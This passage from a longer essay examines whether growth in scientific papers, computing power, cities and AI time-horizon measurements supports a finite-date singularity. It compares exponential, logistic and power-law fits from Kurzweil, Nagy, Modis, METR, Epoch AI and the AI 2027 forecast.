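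Price conjectured that the logarithm of the number of papers an author has written measures the difficulty of the achievement, because going from one paper to two seems about as hard as going from 100 to 200. He thought the logarithm of the number of authors or journals might similarly measure the stature of a whole field. If knowledge also grows as the logarithm of the number of papers, the exponential growth of papers since 1952 has added the same amount of knowledge every 14 years.

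If a count had a singularity, its logarithm would have one too, but the singularity in the logarithm would be almost impossible to notice. In the worked example, where x = 100/(100 − t), x grows 365-fold between year 99 and one day before year 100, from 100 to 36,500. Knowledge, on Price's measure, little more than doubles, as the natural logarithm of x rises from 4.6 to 10.5.

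## Technology measures and the hand-over from one technology to the next

A count of papers can't show one technology replacing another, because a paper about vacuum tubes counts the same as a paper about microchips. Measures of performance, such as calculations per second, put both devices on one scale. This makes them the natural way to test the best reply to the saturation objection. According to that reply, each technology levels off, but people move on to a better one, so the total keeps growing. *What Next?*, a list of research goals for information technology, accepts that exponential growth can't last forever, but points out that for a hundred years the industry had overcome every barrier it met.

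### Adding up S-curves

Suppose each technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times its predecessor's. The newest technology soon makes up most of the total, because the ceilings of all the earlier ones add up to only about a ninth of its own. The shape of the total then depends on how the ceilings and the gaps between technologies change.

| Each new ceiling | Gaps between technologies, in years | Total in the long run |
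|---|---|---|
| half the last | any | levels off at twice the first ceiling |
| equal to the last | 20, 20, 20, … | rises in a straight line |
| ten times the last | 20, 40, 80, … | grows like t^3.3, with a falling percentage rate |
| ten times the last | 20, 20, 20, … | grows exponentially, at 12% a year |
| ten times the last | 20, 10, 6.7, 5, … | superexponential, but never infinite |
| ten times the last | 20, 16, 12.8, … | power law towards a date, 100 years after the start |

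So a hand-over can lead to almost any pattern of growth, or to no growth at all. Someone who argues that another technology will take over still has to say how much better it will be and how soon it will arrive.

The table also assumes that each technology can climb its curve in the time available. On a logistic curve, percentage growth never exceeds its starting rate, r. The growth rate of a total is a weighted average of the growth rates of its parts, so it can't exceed the highest r among them. For the total to reach infinity, new technologies must arrive more often and each must also have a higher r than the last, without limit. Any minimum generation time would prevent this.

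### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that computing has met these demands. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. The machines belong to five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, but the combined record accelerates. Performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that in this "cascade of S-curves" each curve is steeper than those before it.

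Kurzweil also holds that the time between paradigm shifts, in technology as a whole, halves every decade. This does not imply a singularity date, because the gaps halve with each decade rather than with each shift, so they shrink only about as fast as in the table's fifth row. Kurzweil's "Singularity" is therefore a period of very fast change in which growth rates stay finite.

His equations give the same result. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to V times N, where N is spending on computing:

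dW/dt = c·N·W

If N is constant, W grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of W, and W is a double exponential with no singularity date. (The essay's solution is a slower curve, like e^(t²), but the curve fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) Sandberg objects that N should itself depend on W, since better technology makes the economy richer. Any positive feedback of this kind would bring the singularity back, so its absence depends on the convenient assumption that spending does not respond to W.

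In the essay, Kurzweil estimated the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They did so on the standard benchmark in 2013, so that forecast was good. He expected the same computing power to cost $1,000 around 2023. A high-end gaming graphics card cost about $1,600 that year, or a little over $900 in 2001 money. It did about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision and about 7 × 10^14 at the low precision that neural networks can use. Even the low-precision figure is roughly 30 times lower than he forecast.

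On his curve, a factor of 30 corresponds to only about five years. But the curve holds only if doubling times keep shrinking, and for the fastest supercomputers they have lengthened. The top speed took 11 years to rise from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, between 1997 and 2008, and 14 years to rise from there to 10^18, in 2022. In the second period it still grew by over 60% a year, but growth was no longer accelerating.

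### A century of record-breaking machines

The most careful statistical test of the combined curve is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011). It uses six series, which measure storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that beat every earlier one, so the series follow the envelope of the S-curves directly.

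They fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter λ. If λ is zero, the curve is an exponential. If λ is negative, it is a power law towards a date tc, with m = −1/λ, and its doubling time falls linearly to zero at tc. Their method also allowed for neighbouring errors tending to be alike, which simpler fits ignore. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so they rejected the exponential.

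Performance grew faster and faster for more than a century, across several complete changes of technology, which supports the hand-over reply.

The evidence gives much weaker support for a singularity date. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainties in the dates "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, neither of which has a singularity date. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the power law in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the power law in four. The differences were too small to choose between the curves.

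The pair of exponentials is a serious alternative, because a single change of pace would explain the acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus, using a separate set of computer speeds, saw a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues object that if growth can change pace once, it can do so again, so such a curve will probably forecast badly. That is true, and the lengthening doubling times of supercomputers look like another such change, this time to a slower pace, but a forecaster using the power law would have missed it too.

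Other researchers think a constant rate of improvement describes most technologies well enough. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews studies of individual technologies and concludes that long-run improvement is exponential. Short stretches can look like S-curves, but the flattening is temporary, as it was for the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips. This counts against treating every slow decade as a ceiling, but also against models in which the rate itself keeps rising.

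Similar disagreements arise outside computing. Sandberg reports that François Meyer and Jacques Vallee argued in 1975 that power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting had all grown superexponentially, probably along hyperbolas made of smaller logistic curves. They expected either "soft regulation" or a catastrophe to end this growth. A hand-over to a faster technology can also fail without a catastrophe, as in air travel, where airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. For world output, Robin Hanson found that three exponential phases fitted better than a hyperbola. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting phase, every 909 years in the farming phase and every 6.3 years in the industrial phase.

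### How much the whole world can store, send and compute

Models of people and ideas require the world's total technological capacity, but records give only the performance of the best machine. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated this total for 1986 to 2007. General-purpose computing grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal, since broadcasting grew about as fast as the world economy and computing nearly ten times as fast.

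*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) is a follow-up with slightly revised figures. It adds graphics processors and the chips inside other machines, such as microcontrollers in cars and microwaves. The growth rates below are calculated from its totals. The last column shows what would have happened if general-purpose computing had grown at its average rate of 61% a year throughout, and special-purpose computing at its average rate of 86%.

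| Period | World computing at the end, in instructions per second | Yearly growth | Growth if both parts grew steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 63% | 78% |
| 1993–2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 87% | 82% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 95% | 85% |

World computing accelerated by more than the figures in the last column account for. Some of the rise came from general-purpose machines falling from 41% to 3% of the total. More of it came from a hand-over among special-purpose chips, as graphics processors overtook microcontrollers in the mid-1990s.

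These three growth rates also show that a short record is a poor guide to tc. If growth follows a power law, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at tc. A line through the first two periods reaches zero in about 2022, and a line through the last two does so in about 2100.

The acceleration can't have continued. If world computing had kept growing at even 95% a year, it would have reached about 7 × 10^25 instructions per second by 2026. That would take nearly a hundred of the graphics cards described above for every person on Earth, or about a dozen if low-precision calculations count. The world doesn't have that many, so total computing has grown more slowly since 2007 than it did just before. It's hard to say how much more slowly without another inventory of the same kind.

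Physical limits don't explain the slowdown. According to Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?*, a theoretical formula puts Earth's maximum storage capacity at about 10^56 bits. Growing at 23% a year, storage would take almost four centuries from 2007 to reach that limit.

### Modis's case that the envelope also bends

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. He thinks the hand-overs from one technology to the next also follow an S-curve. If he is right, a chain of S-curves that looks exponential is the early part of a larger S-curve. This is plausible, but it doesn't show where on the larger curve we are.

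To find out, he compiled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, then

complexity added ∝ 1/(time to the next milestone)

In practice, Modis's measure of complexity is a measure of the gaps between milestones. An exponential means the gaps keep shrinking, while his bell-shaped curve means they shrink until about the present and then lengthen. The same milestones have also been used to support two other forecasts, which are incompatible with his and with each other. Kurzweil plotted them and saw continuing acceleration, while *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats the series as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity.

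In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that an exponential trend would bring milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none came. His own curve put the next milestone around 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) still expected it around then, and another around 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone as important as the internet, and moved the next one to 2050–2052.

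By Modis's own reckoning, the milestone came 15 years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic predicted. This slightly favors the logistic, but Modis decided what counted as a milestone, and a supporter of Kurzweil could easily argue that smartphones belonged on the list.

The newer study pools 128 events from several lists, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied, to reduce this subjectivity. It groups them into 14 clusters using time intervals that get wider further into the past. Two ancient milestones can therefore merge into one even if they are as far apart as two recent ones that stay separate. As a result, the method itself creates some of the shrinking in the gaps between milestones that it is supposed to measure. This undermines the evidence for past acceleration, on which both sides rely, at least as much as the evidence for a peak.

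### Innovations that must arrive ever sooner

The Bettencourt–West model gives a reason why the gaps would have to shrink. In Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a city of N people produces resources Y0·N^β. Keeping one person going costs R a year, and adding one costs E. Whatever is left after upkeep goes into growth, so

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

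If β is below 1, the city grows along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling. If β is above 1, larger cities produce more per person, and a big enough city reaches infinity at a finite date. When upkeep is small compared with output, the time left is about

E/((β − 1)·Y0·N^(β−1))

Data from hundreds of cities in the United States put β, the exponent relating a city's output to its population N, at about 1.12 for wages and 1.27 for patents. When β is above 1, the growth model predicts that N becomes infinite in a finite time. In practice, resources run short before then, and the city collapses unless an innovation starts a new period of growth. N is larger at the start of each period, so the next innovation is needed sooner.

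The best fit to New York's history has β = 1.09, so each doubling of population shortens the time available before the next innovation by only 6%. If the first interval between innovations is 25 years and the city's population doubles in each interval, the next three can last at most 23.5, 22 and 21 years. Because the intervals shrink by a constant ratio, even an endless series of them adds up to a finite time, about 410 years. Innovation therefore postpones each singularity, but the whole series leads to a later one, which is close to Johansen and Sornette's claim that innovation "feeds" the singularity. The series follows a power law with m = 1/(β − 1), or about 11.

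As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's population went through successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth, with brief slowdowns between them. The evidence comes from one city, and the researcher has to decide where each burst begins. New York also stopped following the pattern long ago. It had 7.9 million people in 1950 and 8.8 million in 2020, yet it kept getting richer without an accelerating series of innovations or a lasting collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues measured β for wages and patents by comparing large and small cities in one year, which doesn't show that a single city speeds up as it grows.

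Computing fails the test more clearly. Kurzweil dates the transistor to about 1947 and the integrated circuit to about 1958, a gap of 11 years. Nothing has displaced integrated circuits in the 68 years since. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over in the 2010s. Manufacturers now stack some chips, which could count as a sixth paradigm or as an improvement to the fifth. If gaps in computing alone had halved every decade since 1958, there would have been more than a hundred new paradigms by now.

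The hand-overs did not speed up, so they can't be what kept computing growing. Growth continued because a single technology had far more room to improve than its critics expected. A defender of the theory could add that smaller innovations, such as new chip designs, did arrive faster. That may be true, but then the theory needs a rule for which innovations count.

The next invention may also not arrive in time for the hand-over. New technologies are often thought to combine old ones, so that the number of possible combinations grows explosively. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, show that this leads to a singularity only under some conditions, which depend on how quickly old technologies stop being useful in new combinations.

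### Computers in place of people

The most ambitious proposed hand-over is from brains to computers. Population fell below its hyperbolic curve at about the time computers began to spread, so perhaps the world's total thinking capacity stayed on the curve. The table uses the inventory of world computing to check this. It shows how many extra people the 1960 population formula required, and how many people the world's computers would replace at two exchange rates. The first rate uses Kurzweil's estimate that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The second uses the suggestion that a person counts for about as much as a smartphone, which in 2007 ran at roughly 5 × 10^8 instructions per second.

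| Year | People missing from the 1960 curve | Computers, at Kurzweil's rate | Computers, at the smartphone rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.7 billion | 90 people | 3.6 billion people |
| 2007 | 2.6 billion | 9,800 people | 390 billion people |

The two rates differ by a factor of 40 million, and neither they nor any fixed rate between them would keep the total on the curve. From 2000 to 2007, the number of missing people rose less than fourfold, while computing rose 109-fold. At a fixed rate, computers that exactly filled the gap in 2000 would have overfilled it about thirtyfold by 2007. Letting each unit of computing count for less as the total grows can restore the fit, but then the rate is chosen to make the total match the curve.

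The count also includes much computing that isn't thinking. In 2007, 97% of the capacity was in special-purpose chips, mostly used to draw images on screens. Hilbert and López left people out of their inventory because they assumed that human thinking capacity had stayed roughly constant. That is reasonable compared with a 270,000-fold rise in computing, but it means they never intended human and computer capacity to be added together.

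A better test ignores the exchange rate and compares predicted with actual technological growth. In the model of people and ideas, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to thinking capacity. On the 1960 curve, that capacity rose more than ninefold between 1960 and 2020, so the growth rate of technology should have risen by the same factor. Neither output per person nor the number of scientific papers shows anything close to that acceleration.

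Sandberg describes another substitution, proposed by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in which parents have fewer children but invest more in each. Education could then make up for the smaller number of children. It surely did to some extent, but years of schooling can't keep multiplying as the population once did.

In *1960*, Scott Alexander suggests that AI could let money buy researchers directly, even if it is no smarter than people. This suggestion doesn't depend on computers having already filled the gap. Industrial machines couldn't turn money into researchers, because a tractor can do a farmer's work but can't invent anything.

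If output is proportional to the level of technology times the number of machine researchers, and a fixed share of it pays for more machines, then the two-equation model of people and ideas applies with machines in place of people, and growth is again hyperbolic. This model also includes the feedback from knowledge to spending that Kurzweil's equations lack. The date depends on whether technology pays for its own researchers and whether those researchers can do all of the research.

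The second condition is harder to meet. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that when production needs many inputs, the one that improves most slowly becomes the bottleneck. Computing power had been doubling every two years, but the training of people who understood both computers and a particular business had not kept pace, which limited what computers added to the economy. Similarly, if people must still do a tenth of the work in every research project, and their number is fixed, machines can increase the amount of research at most tenfold. Growth would then slow unless machines could also do the remaining tenth.

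### What would count as evidence

A useful measurement would start from research rather than chips. It would estimate how many hours skilled people would have needed to produce the machines' results, what those hours would have cost, and whether the total grows with the economy. The exchange rate between human and machine research would then come from work that both can do, independently of the curve. The final check is whether technology improves faster as the total rises. If machine research multiplied but technology kept improving at its old rate, that would be evidence against the substitution argument.

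The measure also has to stay the same throughout. Nagy and colleagues could compare vacuum tubes with microchips because calculations per second mean the same thing for both. But switching from headcounts to computing power after population growth slowed replaces a quantity that had stopped fitting the curve with one that was still rising. At almost any time some technology is in the steep part of its S-curve, so such a replacement is nearly always available. Even if each of ten independent candidates had only a one-in-ten chance of resembling the curve by luck, at least one would do so about 65% of the time.

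Fisher and Severini describe an early example of such a change. The historian Henry Adams began in 1904 with the doubling of coal output, later extended his law of acceleration to "Thought", and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil makes a subtler change in his forecasts. From 2000 onwards, he counts the simpler calculations that neural networks use. These are at least 100 times cheaper, which he estimates is worth about six years of progress.

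A change of measure can still be legitimate if a theory calls for it in advance. Someone who thinks AI will return growth to a hyperbolic curve could publish the measure, the conversion rate and the range of dates now, and keep them fixed as the data come in.

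## Measures of AI capability

Testing whether AI will return growth to a power law requires a measure defined before anyone fitted curves to it. METR's time horizon comes close to meeting this requirement. METR introduced it in March 2025, publishes the underlying data and adds new AI models after their release. Others have since fitted the time horizon data with a power law that diverges at a finite date, an S-curve and several superexponential curves. Three of the resulting singularity dates have already passed.

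### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, more than a hundred of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times they take to complete it. Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

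p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon h measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

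The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. METR (2026) revised the second figure down from 165 days after enlarging its task set, so the choice of tasks changed the estimated doubling time by a fifth. In its original paper, METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

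### A singularity date for the time horizon

After METR published GPT-5's result, the phase-transition proposal was fitted to the series as a power law in the time remaining until a particular date. Each choice of the exponent m gave a different date.

| Exponent (m) | Singularity date | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
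| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

The fit kept improving until m reached about 40, but the author preferred values up to 3, based on assumptions about AI rather than on the data. Exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and the author thought that a model capable of month-long tasks should be within a few months of handling tasks of any length.

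Each extra unit of m moves the singularity about six months later. This is the same trade-off between date and exponent, here for a continuous growth rate of about 1.84 a year. If that spacing held, m = 40 would put the singularity in the mid-2040s. Over a few years of data, a power law with such a large exponent is almost an exponential, so a fit that keeps improving as m rises suggests that an exponential describes the data better.

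A reader who reran the code found that it had fitted the power law to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then scored both by their errors on the horizons. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because a fit to logarithms can leave large errors on the longest horizons. When the reader fitted both curves to the horizons, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.209 for the power law with m = 2. Fitting both to logarithms made the power law look much worse. The author accepted the correction.

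Still, results from two later Anthropic models support the power law more than the correction suggests. The table extends each curve from GPT-5's result to those models' release dates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the measured horizons.

| Model | Measured horizon | Exponential | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
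| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.7 | 21 | 10 |

The curve with m = 3 came closest both times. This is weak evidence, because METR enlarged its task set in between and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) includes all three forecasts. But it does show that the exponential's better fit in 2025 didn't make it the better forecast.

The same curve then implied a one-month horizon in late July 2026 and an infinite one on 15 November. Five days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results, from much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them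 to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The curve therefore described the first six months after the fit quite well but was wrong about its singularity, as both critics and defenders of such fits would expect.

### An S-curve for the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling and absolute growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, so the fitted ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

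The S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves. The same mismatch had made the power law look better than it should have a few months earlier. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, and offer the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

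The paper's forecast failed immediately. Opus 4.5, released within a week of the last model in the paper's data, already had a time horizon of about five hours, and METR had published that result nearly seven weeks before the paper appeared. Alexander used the Opus 4.6 result to argue against the paper.

Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by a factor for "reasoning", the practice of training models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first such model in September 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. The product of the two factors stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

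This is the hand-over described in the previous section, except that the technologies' contributions are multiplied instead of added. In the simplest version, several technologies improve at the same time, and the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates. The product therefore grows exponentially at first, slows each time one technology levels off, and stops growing when the last one does.

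METR's newest results came more than four months after the two forecasts should have begun to diverge, and they show no plateau on tasks with checkable answers, which counts against the model. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough has taken over from reasoning, but the model doesn't define a breakthrough, so they could say this whenever growth continued.

### Testing the curves on later data

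The research organisation Epoch AI ran the fairest comparison so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, scored their predictions of later results, and repeated this as the early part grew. The main score was the error over the following six months. It used four measures:

- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number
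- an index of mathematics tests
- an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools

On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A straight line through the logarithm of the horizon means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, so these fits include a change in growth rate but no singularity date. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

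Epoch AI's hyperbola is a more extreme curve than the one in the 2025 fit. It was

ln h = a + b/(t0 − t)

where t0 is the singularity date. Here the logarithm of the horizon follows a hyperbola, and the horizon itself grows like e^(b/(t0 − t)), which near t0 is steeper than any power law. On an ordinary power law towards a date, the logarithm rises only as −m·ln(tc − t), and none of the eight curves had that form. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so an ordinary power law with a large exponent might have done so too. The test makes a singularity unnecessary for explaining the data without ruling one out.

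Some of the acceleration could also come from the tests. METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones. A long task requires many correct steps, so a small gain in the reliability of each step produces a large gain in success. Steady progress could therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. New tests in mathematics and coding also appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which are good at those subjects.

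A smooth curve fitted across a single change of pace treats that change as continuing acceleration, so a date estimated from the curve may be wrong. The pair of exponentials that Nagy and colleagues fitted to older computing records raised the same problem.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. This curve is a power law with m of about 6.6, and it reaches infinity after 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling.

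A computational physicist worked through the forecast's code and published a long critique. One objection is that the singularity date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The date depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how much less time each later doubling takes than the one before, which the forecasters set at 10%. They allowed the first doubling to take anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the singularity 25 to 90 months away, but at first they treated the 10% as exact. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity would be 90 months away at 5% and 30 months away at 15%.

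One critic fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time-horizon data. Both fit about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months, so the data can't be used to choose between the two forecasts.

The critic also projected the model's assumption about AI-assisted research backwards in time, and found it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster at the start of the forecast than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by between 3% and 30%. Such checks are useful because they test the model's mechanism against the past.

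The forecasters use the curve only until AI becomes a "superhuman coder", so they don't forecast an infinite horizon. They also agree that the data barely distinguish an exponential from a superexponential. Their main argument is that someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. The critic doubts that this holds for AI systems that learn from examples, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. Both positions are reasonable, but neither leads to a figure of 10%.

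Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the *AI 2027* curve with time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the original curve is more than 100 times too high for both companies. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI's contribution to AI research is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

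Naam compares tidy test tasks with messy real work, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. If real work were 33 times harder, the singularity date, tc, wouldn't change, because dividing a power law by a constant doesn't affect tc. On an exponential that doubles every 131 days, the same factor would mean a delay of about 22 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either forecast. If the gap is growing, it isn't a constant factor, and a date fitted to the test results would be too early for real work.

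### When a test runs out of tasks

Most tests of AI report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, so their scores have a ceiling of 100%, as one of the series in Pedersen's essay did. METR designed the time horizon to avoid this, since a task can be any length. In practice, the time horizon is limited by the tasks METR has, and most of those in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Early in 2026, even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, according to METR (2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

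A ceiling of this kind doesn't necessarily look like one. Suppose that β = 1 and that the hardest part of a test is 20 tasks of 16 hours each. The formula for the horizon then gives:

| Long tasks failed | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 80% | 64 hours |
| 2 of 20 | 90% | 144 hours |
| 1 of 20 | 95% | 304 hours |
| none | 100% | infinite |

Success on one more task doubles the horizon, and success on the last task makes it infinite. METR's actual fit also uses the short tasks and includes a correction that discourages extreme results, but the estimates then depend on the size of that correction. METR (2026) found that fixing a mistake in the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

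The raw scores also show that METR's tasks are running out. Each doubling of the horizon has come with roughly 6 percentage points more of the tasks solved, so there is room for only about 17 doublings between 0 and 100%. Starting from two seconds, 15 doublings already reach 18 hours. As the tasks run out, AI progress will soon appear to level off on a chart of the scores, but it may appear to shoot upwards on a chart of the horizons.

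As the newsletter Understanding AI concluded, Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that much too low.

The measurements become least reliable in the last stretch before the fitted singularity date, tc, when the data contain the most information about it. METR's longer tasks help, but they are expensive to time, so METR more often has to estimate how long a person would need. Any error in those estimates directly affects the measured time horizon.

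### When infinity is harmless

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a real quantity can be infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails. This is an exception to the simplest objection to singularity dates, that no real quantity can be infinite.

Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its jobs, and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a year:

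| Year | Reliability | Jobs per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is x = 100/(10 − t), an exact hyperbola with a singularity in year 10. The middle column is a straight line. Physicists call an infinity that disappears under a different choice of measure a coordinate singularity. The best-known example is at the edge of a black hole, where physicists took decades to recognise that the infinity in the original equations was an artefact.

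Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean only that a model completes tasks of any length with perfect reliability, provided they are the kind in the test. The model could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, and another model could solve harder problems with much less computing. The horizon is a length of time rather than a speed, so even an infinite horizon would give little reason to expect the generation time of AI research to fall towards zero. By Ord's theorem, capability itself can reach a singularity only if that happens.

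An infinite time horizon is therefore not reason enough to reject a singularity date, but it would not mean unlimited intelligence either. Perfect reliability is also rare. If faulty instructions in the test always made 1% of jobs go wrong, the hyperbola in the table would stop at 100 jobs per failure, even though that quantity has no upper limit in principle.

Changing the scale of a measure doesn't always remove a singularity, a date on which the measure becomes infinite. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating. But Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. If either measure became infinite on some date, so would the other. Ord therefore finds that the choice between a measure and its logarithm affects whether growth looks superexponential, but not whether it has a singularity. A change of scale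 can remove a singularity when only one of the two measures has a ceiling. Reliability, for example, can't exceed 100%, but the number of jobs completed per failure has no limit.

### Chips, power, data and experiments

AI itself also faces limits outside the tests, such as the money developers need to buy chips. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) tracks one source of that money, the revenue of the leading companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Todd's breakdown explains this seemingly superexponential growth without either company's growth accelerating. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. As with brains and computers, the total is a sum of two exponentials and has no singularity.

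Tenfold yearly growth can't last long. At that rate, a company with yearly revenue of $100 billion would pass the output of the world, roughly $120 trillion, in just over three years. Electricity sets a similar limit. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's supply in 2024, so their consumption could double only about six times before they used all of it. More efficient chips would get more computing from the same power, but a shortage of money or power stations would slow growth well before either limit.

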